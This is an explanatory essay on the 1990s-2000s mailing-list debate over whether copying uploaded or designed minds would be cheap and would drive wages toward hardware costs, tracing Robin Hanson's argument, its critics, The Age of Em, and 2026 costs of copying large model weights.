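# Are digital minds cheap to copy? The early debate on the economics of artificial general intelligence

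## Who argued about copying minds, and what did they claim?

The economics of digital minds is the study of how work, wages and growth would change if software could do people's mental work. Each new lawyer needs about two decades of schooling, but someone can copy a program from one computer to ten thousand in an afternoon. If a lawyer's mind were a program, the supply of lawyers would depend on how fast someone could find computers to run them on, and economists would have to rethink the usual reasons why skilled work pays well.

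Members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians from 1991 and SL4 from 2000, debated the cost of copying digital minds long before anyone had one to sell. One side held that anyone who had one digital mind could make more at almost no cost, so copies would flood the labour market. Sceptics answered that hardware, training, organisation and the first copy would stay expensive. Much of the disagreement arose because people on the lists used "cost" to mean several different things.

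### Two routes to a mind in software

An upload, also called a brain emulation or "em", is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. Robin Hanson, who had worked in artificial intelligence before he turned to economics, described how one might be made in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay in the small futurist magazine *Extropy*. Researchers would learn how small parts of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state in response to their neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run a model built from that record on a computer. If the models of the parts were good enough, the upload would behave as the original person did.

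Hanson argued that people could copy a mind without understanding how the brain thinks. He compared the job to porting, in which a programmer moves an old program to a new machine and has to know the program's language, but not how the program works.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) covers any software that can do the range of mental work people do, whether its makers design it, train it or copy it from a brain. List members mostly wrote "AI", and meant a mind that programmers would build from scratch.

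Whether a digital mind is uploaded or designed hardly matters to the argument about copying. Both kinds consist of information stored on a computer, and that information can be copied to another computer. So people who disagreed about which kind would arrive first could still argue about the economics of both at once.

Uploads and designed minds also differ. An upload of a contract lawyer, to use Hanson's example, could practice contract law from her first morning, but she would want a tolerable standard of living before she agreed to be copied. A designed mind might need years of teaching and might want nothing at all. Its designers would understand it at least partly, so they could keep improving it, whereas an upload reproduces a brain that nobody understands.

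### What "cheap to reproduce" leaves out

The slogan that intelligence is cheap to reproduce conflates four costs, which payroll software can illustrate. The first-copy cost is what a company spends to write the software, say $10 million. For a digital mind, it would include the research and the scanning or training. The copying cost is the few cents of bandwidth needed to send the program to another customer. The running cost covers the computer, electricity and maintenance that the customer needs for as long as the program is in use. The fitting cost covers entering the firm's pay scales and teaching its clerks to use the software, which must happen before it can pay anyone correctly. For a digital mind, fitting means teaching a copy a particular job and organising it with other workers.

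Economists would class the first-copy cost as a fixed cost, since it stays the same for one customer or a million. With ten customers, each has to cover $1 million of the programmers' bill. With 100,000 customers, the share drops to $100. The other three costs make up the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. The first copy can therefore be very expensive even if the next one is almost free.

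The same sum works for minds. Let the first copy cost $F$, and let each of $n$ copies cost $c$ to duplicate, $f$ to fit to its job and $r$ a year to run. Over $T$ years the cost per copy is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c + f + rT$$

If $F$ is a billion dollars and there are a million copies, the first term comes to $1,000 per copy. But if the hardware and power for each copy cost $100,000 a year, every copy would still cost more than $100,000 in its first year, however many were made, unless bulk orders lowered the price of computers. The enthusiasts based their case on the first two terms, while the sceptics mostly had the last two in mind.

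Fitting is the hardest of these to classify. Some teaching has to happen only once. If one copy is trained as a tax accountant and then duplicated, the expense moves from $f$ to $F$. Other teaching differs from copy to copy, such as a particular client's affairs or whom to ask in a particular office. Hanson conceded in 1994 that for most jobs "most learning comes from watching and working with co-workers", which puts much of the teaching in the second group, at least while the co-workers are ordinary humans.

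A low marginal cost doesn't guarantee a low price. Hanson thought the economics of training uploads could be much like those of software, with sellers charging well above marginal cost to recover a large initial outlay.

### The lists and the people on them

The Extropians list grew out of the magazine that carried Hanson's essay. Max More, a philosopher from Oxford, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had friends in the movement. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, and Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the e-mail list a year later. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, More (2001) remembered Metzger as an "incredibly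 prolific poster" who one day stopped posting.

For several years the list was private, and its paying subscribers mostly knew one another. Greg Burch (1998), writing as a director of the institute, said in the notice *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that the fee had been dropped and strangers had begun to join a little over three years earlier. In July 1996 the list moved to a server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and posts began to appear in a public archive.

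The welcome file that McFadzean (1996) reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* describes the readers the institute expected. They shared an interest in "overcoming human limits through science, technology, and reason", and their topics ranged from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and nanotechnology to the economics of the future. Many called themselves libertarians, and Goertzel thought the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. The file also warned that anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored.

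Members seldom had to defend private property or free contract to each other, so in their posts on wages they often assumed both without saying so. The sceptics were insiders too. Those who objected to the price of running an upload usually had no objection to the idea of uploading, so their objections deserve more attention than the same remarks from people who thought the idea absurd.

SL4 was narrower in scope and stricter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who posted often on Extropians, started it when he was twenty. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early member, describes a breakaway from Extropians where "the big one was AGI", especially whether AGI would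 be safe or dangerous by default. Wages came up less. Yudkowsky moderated the list and did not want beginners' questions on it. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one.

The surviving record is much fuller from July 1996, when the public archive begins. For the five years before that, a reader today depends largely on the magazine and on people's memories. When Harvey Newstrom mentioned in June 1999 that nobody had archived the early years, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in capital letters about the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in the same thread, reassured him that he had kept practically everything from 1991 or 1992 onward. For the later period, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which introduces a search tool for the old posts, counts about 130,000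 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or more than forty a day.

People who posted that often wrote quickly. A typical example is *The Upload Economy* (YakWaxx, 1997), which covers the subject in a couple of paragraphs. It argues that in an uploaded society you are the product, others copy the parts of you they like, and you have to market yourself well enough that they do. It doesn't mention prices or computers. Hanson urged members to post worked-out papers and essays, and More (1999) agreed with him in *New horizons for the Extropians list*.

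Posters also changed their minds. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that he had once been wrong to think superintelligent machines would inevitably be benevolent. A mailing-list post is therefore much better evidence of what its author thought when writing it than of a settled view.

### From *Mind Children* to the 2008 debate

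Uploading was already familiar when the list began. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the scene that *Pattern Identity* retells, a robot surgeon opens a patient's anaesthetised skull and places its hand on the brain's surface. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, published an essay in 1993 on what he called the singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future hard to foresee. More (1996) included both men in the reading list he attached to *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's statement of beliefs. In his 1994 essay, Hanson added an analysis of supply and demand, which led him to forecast that copying would drive wages down.

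In 1996 members of the list argued over what a person could get done with a million copies of himself. Lyle Burkhead, one of the doubters in those years, criticized the idea that intelligent machines would soon make goods free. Hal Finney, a programmer, was one of the more careful contributors. Giulio Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* identifies him as the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction. In September 1998 Hanson spent two weeks trying to hold the list to Vinge's own version of the singularity, and gave up when Vinge would not commit to a specific forecast. Hanson also drafted a paper that year that put machine intelligence into a standard model of economic growth.

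The argument about costs peaked in July 2000, in threads that grew out of a dispute over the order in which technologies would arrive. Robert Bradbury, who worked on ageing and is best known for imagining computers the size of solar systems, put his hopes in "evoloads", the list's slang for uploads made by tiny machines that replace a living brain bit by bit. The rival "copyload" is made by copying a brain's structure, which would probably destroy the brain but might not require advanced nanotechnology. Billy Brown, who worked in computing, also regularly argued on the list about what software could do and how soon.

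Bradbury was answering a message that put the price of a first upload at under a billion dollars and predicted that a few thousand early uploads, or even a few tens, would dominate the upload economy before any evoload appeared. He did not dispute the price, but he objected that the machine would fill a room and have a very large electricity bill, and that it would take 10 to 15 years for running an upload to cost less than feeding a real person. Until then, he expected uploads to be an interesting research tool with little effect on the general economy.

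Hanson (2000), in *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, replied that Bradbury was assuming a sudden transition. If destructive uploading cost $100 billion one day and non-destructive uploading cost $1,000 the next, ordinary people might upload early enough to share in the market. If the price fell gradually, it would at some point become profitable to upload exactly one person and make billions of copies. By the time millions of people could afford the procedure, copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might have taken nearly all the work.

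Hanson focused on the cost of making the first copy, while Bradbury focused on the cost of running each one. In Hanson's scenario, the copies must earn back what the first one cost to make. A million copies could earn back even $100 billion in a year if each made $100,000 more than it cost to run. Bradbury argued that early copies would earn nothing beyond their running costs, because those costs would be enormous. But his test, that a copy be cheaper to run than a person is to feed, was stricter than necessary. An employer would compare a copy's running cost with a person's salary, and a well-paid lawyer's salary is many times their grocery bill, so copies could start taking the best-paid work years before they met his test. Hanson conceded Bradbury's other objection, that ordinary AI might fill the same jobs before the first upload arrived.

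On SL4 the debate turned to how long companies could profit from selling AI. In December 2004 Justin Corwin, an AI developer, posted an essay on what AI might be worth to investors, in which he expected that companies could sell it for some years much like any other product. Yudkowsky objected that the essay never mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the better version then improves it further. If that happened quickly, there would be no such profitable years. He and Hanson became the main authors of the group blog Overcoming Bias when it opened in November 2006, according to a history on the EA Forum, and in 2008 they argued there at length over whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the economy.

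## Why did Robin Hanson expect copying to drive wages down?

Hanson reached this conclusion before he began to study economics. On 31 December 1990, while working at a NASA research centre in California, he told the newsgroup sci.nanotech that nanotechnology might leave most people near the edge of poverty. In *Down and Out in Nanoland*, Hanson (1990) reasoned that people could copy uploaded minds fairly cheaply, that some would choose to, and minds could then multiply faster than wealth. Average wealth per copy would drop until a typical copy had most of its capital in its own body and faced erasure if it went bankrupt. He ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

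That message described only people spreading what they owned over more and more copies of themselves, with no employers or wages. Hanson added a labour market three years later, over the Christmas break of his first year as a graduate student in economics. He recalls this in Hanson and Hughes, the transcript of a 2006 e-mail debate with the bioethicist James Hughes.

### What the argument needs

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that people will learn to model the small parts of a brain before they learn to design a mind. That order would keep human thinking scarce. Computers would be as powerful as a brain, but nobody could write software that used that power as well as a brain does, so the economy would still produce much less if people worked less. If designed software could already draft contracts as well as a lawyer, nobody would pay to upload the lawyer.

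He also assumed that an upload could earn a living. It might write novels or do mathematics with crude artificial eyes and fingers, and it might eventually do most jobs with a better robot body or a virtual office. He expected human janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

Most of the argument depends on a third premise, that a copy needs no upbringing or schooling. Uploads could therefore multiply as fast as factories could build brains for them, as long as someone paid for the brains.

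Hanson's argument depended on assuming that at least a few uploads would agree to be copied whenever they expected the copy's life to be worth living, and that lenders would advance the money for a new brain and body if the copy could repay the loan from its wages.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if the copy's wages, plus the interest on any money it starts with, would cover what she regards as a minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start life in debt.

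Hanson gave no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. In it, 100,000 contract lawyers each earn $150,000 a year. A copy's brain costs $30,000 a year, including electricity, upkeep and loan repayments on the hardware. The lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living if it had another $10,000 a year to spend on itself, so she will agree to be copied if the copy would earn more than $40,000. Clients spend a fixed $15 billion a year on contract law, so the wage halves when the number of lawyers doubles.

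| Contract lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left after paying for the brain | Is another copy worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| 200,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| 300,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 375,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | No |

Each copy faces the same offer as the original and has the same reasons to accept it, so copying continues until the wage falls to $40,000. Human lawyers who can't or won't live on that leave the profession, and more copies replace them. Hanson pointed out that many lawyers would lose their work even though the total number of lawyers had gone up.

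An economist would first question the assumption that clients spend a fixed $15 billion, but this affects the number of copies more than the final wage. If clients spent $30 billion, there would be 750,000 lawyers at the end instead of 375,000, but each would still earn $40,000 as long as the price of hardware stayed the same.

Most uploads could refuse and it would make little difference. Suppose a thousand lawyers have uploaded, and 999 of them want $70,000 for a copy after it has paid for its brain. They stop copying when the wage reaches $100,000. The thousandth wants only $10,000, so her copies keep coming until the wage is $40,000, and by then most contract lawyers are copies of her. If $r$ is the yearly running cost and $m_i$ is what upload $i$ requires for a copy on top of it, the wage settles at

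$$w = r + \min_i m_i$$

The formula doesn't include the average upload's wishes. If no upload has yet learned a trade, the wage must also cover the cost of learning it, but copies would still enter the trade, financed by loans, whenever the wage was high enough.

Hanson added in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up. A lawyer who could decide for all her copies would stop far short of 375,000, because each new copy would lower the others' pay. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise the decision for this reason, so the "few willing uploads" in his argument must compete with each other.

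Hanson also allowed that the change might be slower, because jobs differ a little and a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Identical minds might do badly in work where originality matters, though he thought standard workers might be valued in contract law, since clients would know what they were getting. The wage in his argument is pay per piece of work, so a fast upload might charge very little per contract and still earn a good deal per hour.

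### Why values would shift towards the cheapest workers

Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for a bare living. Hanson accepted this and agreed that wages would stop falling fairly early if values stayed as they are. But he expected copying to change which values were common.

Among ordinary humans, that kind of change takes many generations. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group could in principle dominate the population eventually, but the world changes much faster than the group grows. An upload's generation lasts only as long as it takes to build a computer, and the copy inherits its parent's entire outlook.

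In the example of the thousand lawyers, none of them has changed her mind about what makes life worth living by the time the wage reaches $40,000. But a random poll of lawyers would now find that nearly all of them think a hard life is well worth having, because nearly all of them would be copies of the one who always thought so.

Hanson expected lenders to speed up the process by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. In a July 2000 mailing list post, he described whom a company would choose if it had a billion dollars to spend on one upload and hoped to sell billions of copies. He wrote that plenty of people are smart and tough, but the company would want someone "meek", who would live modestly, do the job without calling attention to it, let the owner switch them off when necessary, and never think of revolt as long as they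 were treated reasonably. Experimenters might go further and alter minds with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved copy each time. Hanson didn't recommend this and suspected that the natural variety among people would make it unnecessary.

Hanson said the population explosion could end at one of two limits. It would reach a limit of values if almost no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. It would reach a limit of subsistence if any further cut in living standards would harm a copy's work so badly that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. Selection weakens the first limit, so he expected wages to fall towards the second.

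Even then he did not expect copies to become as poor as possible. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply for a while and then run out of money, while those reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of total wealth. The lineages that lasted would earn the best long-term return on their spending, whether on new copies, training or rest. Leisure would survive where it earned back its cost. In the invented example, if a lawyer needs $3,000 worth of rest and company to stay sharp, the $10,000 eventually shrinks to $3,000 and the wage to $33,000.

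### Falling wages and rising wealth

Hanson expected wages per head to fall for humans and uploads alike, but he also expected the total value of everything people own, including land, company shares and the earning power of uploads, to rise. It would therefore be possible to make almost everyone better off.

For an ordinary person, the outcome depends on what they own. To use invented numbers again, suppose someone earns $60,000 from work and $20,000 from shares. If uploads wipe out the salary and the boom multiplies the income from shares by five, they would have $100,000 a year without needing to work. A neighbour with the same salary and no shares would have no income. Hanson advised people to buy mutual funds and property, and to find ways to sell part of their future wages for other assets. He admitted that people might fail to do this and later demand that politicians fix the mistake.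 In that case, he thought it better to tax uploads and copies and give the money to the losers than to ban them. But he conceded in a footnote that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

Hanson thought the copies' poverty was not bad from their own point of view, because they had chosen it, just as parents choose the expense of children over a richer life without them.

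### Hal Finney's objection

Finney had commented on drafts of the essay, and six years later he was still uneasy about this last step. In *Re: Upload Economics*, Finney (2000) argued that an upload that copies itself lowers wages for all the others. Every upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a world with a million copies earning $1,000 each. Yet each might still agree to make one or two copies, perhaps because someone paid it to. Together, these individually sensible decisions would lead to the world none of the uploads wanted, while people who had never uploaded would benefit.

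Hanson replied within the hour that he was only applying the standard economics of population. Anyone who makes a better product hurts competitors. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches people only through prices. In a competitive market, somebody else gains what the competitors lose, so there is no net harm.

We can check this with Finney's numbers. A thousand copies earning $1 million each and a million copies earning $1,000 each both earn $1 billion in total. If one copy joins the first thousand and clients still spend $1 billion, the wage falls to about $999,000. The original thousand lose roughly $999 each, or $999,000 between them, and their clients save exactly that much on the same work. The new copy earns about $999,000 for additional work worth about that much to the clients. If its brain costs less than that to run, the world as a whole is better off.

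David Friedman, an economist whom Hanson thanked in the 1994 essay, makes the same point about babies. Friedman (2006) writes that a child isn't born owning a share of the world's resources, so where resources are privately owned, it must offer something of equal value to get them. Pollution is different because no buyer gains what the neighbours lose. By this reasoning, an upload that takes work from other uploads does no net damage, but one whose waste heat harms its neighbours might.

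Hanson was right that the competition wastes nothing. But Finney had made a narrower claim, that uploads might not favour the outcome of their own choices, and there he had the stronger case. An upload that makes a copy after others have pushed wages down shows only that it prefers having the copy at those wages, not that it likes the wages. Hanson himself assumes, in his footnote about conspiracy, that uploads would hold wages up if they could.

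Later theory supported Hanson's side more firmly, but only under certain conditions. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, but this test is hard to apply when a choice affects who exists. In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) proposed two versions of the test that treat potential people who are never born differently. They proved that free choices about family size are efficient in a standard class of models. The 2006 working paper by Golosov and colleagues states one assumption behind this result, that decisions within each dynasty are themselves efficient. A family of copies who undercut one another for work might not meet that assumption.

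### Who would pay the losers?

Finney had also asked what would happen if uploads counted equally in politics and shared in any redistribution. He wanted to know whether cheap copying would still make everybody richer, or whether people who never uploaded had gained only what the copies lost. Hanson replied that at least one form of redistribution would leave every creature, upload or not, better off than if uploads were banned.

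That may be true, but it seems hard to carry out, because the lawyer in Hanson's example counts a copy's starting money along with its wages. If a government gave every copy $10,000 a year, she would accept a wage $10,000 lower, and copying would continue until the wage had dropped by that amount. There would be more copies, each as poor as before. A grant could raise living standards only if someone also limited the number of copies.

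Bradbury also objected that people would have no incentive to let themselves be copied. People do not expect to compete with their children, he wrote, so why would he let anyone copy his skills? A member who signed as "xgl" thought falling wages would be temporary at worst, because if each new mind produces more than it consumes, people must get richer on average. The arithmetic is wrong, because a newcomer who adds $1,000 to a society with $100,000 per head raises the total but lowers the average.

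Hanson replied to Bradbury that competition produces losers, but in the simplest models the winners gain more than the losers lose, so transfers could leave everybody better off. He acknowledged that typically nobody arranges such transfers, though taxes and court settlements sometimes have that effect. Even without transfers, he argued, people can protect themselves by owning a wide enough range of assets. But this works only for people who have something to invest, which excludes a copy that begins life owing money for its own brain.

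In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz later took up the same problem for worker-replacing machines in general. They conclude that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort anyone's decisions. Their result supports Hanson's third step but does not change the case for his fourth.

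In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". When the two debated in 2006, he demanded transfers from rich to poor. Hanson asked which poor he meant. A million copies of one lawyer are each poor, but as a family they may be very rich. A human has far more money than any copy but also needs far more to stay alive. Hanson added that the poorest of all might be the copies that a wage law prevented anyone from making. Hughes replied that potential people have no rights, and that limits on copying would make perfect sense. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living was a good deed, so preventing vast numbers of such lives was a serious drawback of a policy, though not necessarily a decisive one. By then they were arguing less about wages than about whether it is better to have more people or richer ones, which economics can't settle.

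Hanson and Hughes disagreed less about enforcement. Hanson imagined that hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A man named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers, which would cost him $1 million a year in legal wages. If he instead runs 10,000 copies of himself on hidden computers, he pays $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding them, and the copies are unlikely to report him because they are also John Smith. To stop him, inspectors might have to examine every computer in every country that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that enforcement would require global governance.

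### *The Age of Em*

Hanson dropped the subject for years after colleagues warned that it would hurt his academic career, and took it up again once he had tenure. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk given four years before the book, Hanson (2012) called rapidly falling wages "a very robust prediction" and said that only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent them.

Hanson (2016) kept the same mechanism in *The Age of Em* and estimated its effect on wages. Once companies have scanned a thousand competing humans and found a thousand useful ways to tweak their minds, he estimated, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. The invented lawyer's $40,000 wage, a third above her running cost, is well within that range. As in his 1994 scenario, humans live on their investments, now as something like the retired class of the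 new economy.

The book, unlike the essay, also considers how copying would affect pay differences. Skilled people earn more today because they are scarce, and copying would end that scarcity. In a passage quoted in Caplan's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson infers that most pay differences would disappear, except those that compensate workers for training. Employers who now economise on lawyers because janitors are cheaper would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

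In his 2000 list post, Hanson described the typical worker as a meek servant. He later described typical workers as ems about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. These ems might work twelve hours of their subjective day. They are still poor relative to the cost of their hardware, but they are free of hunger, pain and sickness, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings.

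Reviewers mostly accepted the wage argument and criticized Hanson on other points. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thought the old theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence had failed badly for biological humans but would come true once people could copy minds. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed that a company with a thousand programming jobs would find one brilliant programmer and copy her a thousand times. But in *Book Review: Age of Em*, Alexander (2016) feared that employers wouldn't stop at selecting hard-working people. They could give workers permanent simulated stimulants, or take control of the part of the brain that registers reward, until nothing was left that cared about anything except the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, wandering thoughts and office friendships help people work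 well, so competition would tend to preserve them. His evidence was Alexander himself, who had a demanding full-time job, also wrote long essays, and was, in Hanson's view, just the sort of person an employer would copy.

Caplan's main complaint was about who would get copied. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Caplan 2016) asked why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like humans they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and motivate them with threats of pain. Elsewhere Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that pain seems to motivate only routine physical work, and that threats don't get the best out of the world's few hundred most productive people. But Caplan's docile workaholic closely resembles the meek upload Hanson had described to the Extropians sixteen years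 earlier. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports a later exchange in which Caplan told Hanson that the whole analysis depended on which people companies copied, and that no standard theory could predict this. That is a fair objection to much of the book's social detail, but it barely affects the wage forecast, since robot-like workers would presumably settle for even less.

Only two of the early reviewers Hanson surveyed in *Age of Em Criticism* disputed the low wages themselves. The economist Peter St Onge couldn't believe that one more worker would ever be worth so little, which is an objection about demand. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answered that most people before the industrial era were poor despite taboos about having children. The lawyer example provides a stronger reply. Even if a taboo persuaded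 999 uploads out of a thousand not to copy themselves, the wage would still fall to whatever the last one was willing to accept.

Alexander also doubted the premise that brain emulation would come first. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, and he thought they would build artificial minds long before they could emulate a brain. Developments since then have supported his view. But by 2012 Hanson's wage forecast already no longer depended on uploads. In that talk he derived it from "robots" of any kind, meaning machines that factories can make and that can do most of the work people do. He needed emulation only to predict what the workers would be like. If a designed mind wants nothing for itself, $m_i$ is zero, and the wage can fall all the way to the running cost.

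## Is copying a mind as easy as copying a file?

Hanson's wage argument depends on copies being made faster than the economy grows. On 15 July 2000, Billy Brown disputed this premise in *Upload Economics* (Brown, 2000). He called fast, cheap copying an "artefact" of projecting a very advanced technology into an otherwise unchanged world. If uploads had existed then, he wrote, copying one would have cost millions of dollars and taken a team of highly paid specialists weeks or months. If people could ever duplicate uploads like text files, virtually everything important would by then be software and just as easy to duplicate. People would also be close to learning how to modify minds, which he thought made the subject hard to predict.

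Hanson replied within three hours that he didn't understand the objection about cost. An upload is software, and people could already copy software quickly. Scanning a brain would take a lot of work, but copying the result should be "very easy given another copy of the same hardware". He thought the rest of the reasoning would stop anyone from talking about anything.

Brown made two separate claims in one paragraph. He could be wrong about the price of copying with immature tools and still be right that a world with easy copying would differ from ours in every other way.

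### Copying with the tools of 2000

Brown didn't break down his figure of millions of dollars, but we can try to. In a passage that Hanson had quoted two days earlier, Bradbury guessed that a map of a brain would fill 5 terabytes, or 5 trillion bytes. A fast business line in 2000 carried about 45 million bits a second, so the transfer would have taken a little over ten days. That is roughly in line with Brown's "weeks", but a technician could have started the transfer and left it to run unattended.

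The millions would have paid for the second computer. In his reply, Hanson assumes that computer is already available, which is fair if the question is only what it costs to duplicate information. But this doesn't answer the objection to the wage forecast, because every working copy needs its own machine.

Brown may also have been thinking of a prototype that worked only on one laboratory's hand-built equipment. Moving such a system to a second machine could well have taken specialists months. But they would have solved most of the problems by the tenth machine, and Hanson was forecasting a market with millions of copies.

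### How much code does a brain need?

A year earlier, Brown had argued with Eugen Leitl, another regular on the list, about how difficult uploading would be. Leitl had written that uploading needs "Very little code, a huge sea of data", plus a machine with between a million and a billion processors. Brown (1999), in *Human minds on Windows(?)*, answered that even the simplest approach, a brute-force simulation of the brain's molecules, would take hundreds of millions of lines of extremely complex code. He thought a program that modelled the mind's abstract processes would need much less computing power but might take 10 trillion lines of code, more than humans could ever write.

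Leitl replied that the length of a program doesn't depend on the size of the system it simulates. If every cell in a grid follows the same rule, the programmer writes the rule once and adds processors for more cells. He said such a program fits on a single page. He had never proposed simulating molecules, and he doubted that anyone could reduce the brain's messy circuits to an elegant program. He suggested uploading a nematode worm to find out how much detail the upload required.

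Yudkowsky argued that an elegant description of the mind's algorithms shouldn't need more information than human DNA holds, which he put at 750 megabytes. Brown said his estimates assumed a language like C++. Better languages and code generators might shrink the program by a factor of 200 to 500, from hundreds of millions of lines to about a million.

The evidence since then favours Leitl. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) describes a model of the fruit fly's brain that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires. Every neuron has the same settings, and the strength of each connection is its value in a wiring map multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. The model is therefore a short program with a very large table of connections. Even so, Zanichelli, Schons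 and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models built on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming work.

Leitl had a fair idea of the hardware needed. In a message that Brown quoted, he described a box of about 4,000 signal-processing chips with 2 gigabytes of memory, for perhaps $100,000 to $500,000. He thought it could run a nematode "or even a fruit fly". A recent fly model has about 50 million connections. At 8 bytes each, a table of them would take up 400 megabytes and would have fitted in Leitl's box, but nobody had that table in 1999.

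The dispute was only about making the first copy. If Brown was right, programmers would have to write his hundreds of millions of lines once, and every later copy would include them. Even 500 million lines, at 40 bytes each, would take up 20 gigabytes, less than half a per cent of Bradbury's 5 terabytes.

### Copying a trained model in 2026

Brown's claim about cost is easier to test on trained AI models, because people now copy them every day. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hermes (2026), in *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, calls it the largest model ever released for public download, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral had released a model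 with 1 trillion parameters a few days earlier.

The file's size depends on how precisely it stores each number. The sizes and times in the table are calculated from the parameter counts. The last column is the file size divided by 288 gigabytes, the most memory on a single graphics processor (GPU) in 2025 according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Model and precision | File size | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | GPUs needed to hold it |
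|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes | 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes | 20 |

At full precision, the largest downloadable model happens to be about the size Bradbury guessed for a human brain. Someone with a fast internet connection can copy the model overnight.

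The model can't run until its file is loaded into the memory of suitable processors. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each word fragment, but the set changes from one fragment to the next, so in practice all of them have to stay in memory. The GPUs in the table are only enough to hold the weights, and the model needs more memory for whatever it is working on. So "another copy of the same hardware" means at least a server well filled with GPUs, and its price matters more to the economics than the cost of the download.

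Specialist engineers still have to split the weights across the processors, install software that supports the model's design, and check that the answers come out right. If the design is unusual, someone has to write that software first, but everyone else can then download it along with the weights. For a team that already runs large models, installing another is more likely to take hours or days than months. Copying does require the specialists Brown describes, but most of their work is part of the first-copy cost.

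Copying models is now routine. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosts over three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so someone who can copy a model may still be unable to make one like it. Anyone with the hardware can have another K3.1 Pro, but very few organisations could train its successor. The best models can't be downloaded because their owners keep the weights private, though Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind.

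### What the copy brings with it

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. A separate working memory holds the current conversation, and the operator usually clears it afterwards. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a copy of them made after a year of use contains no more knowledge than one made on the first day.

Suppose a model has spent a week on one client's contracts. Everything it has learned about the client is in its working memory and any notes it saved. An operator can copy those too, so both copies can continue from the same point. But the client has to decide whether to give its passwords and permissions to the second copy, as it would for a new employee.

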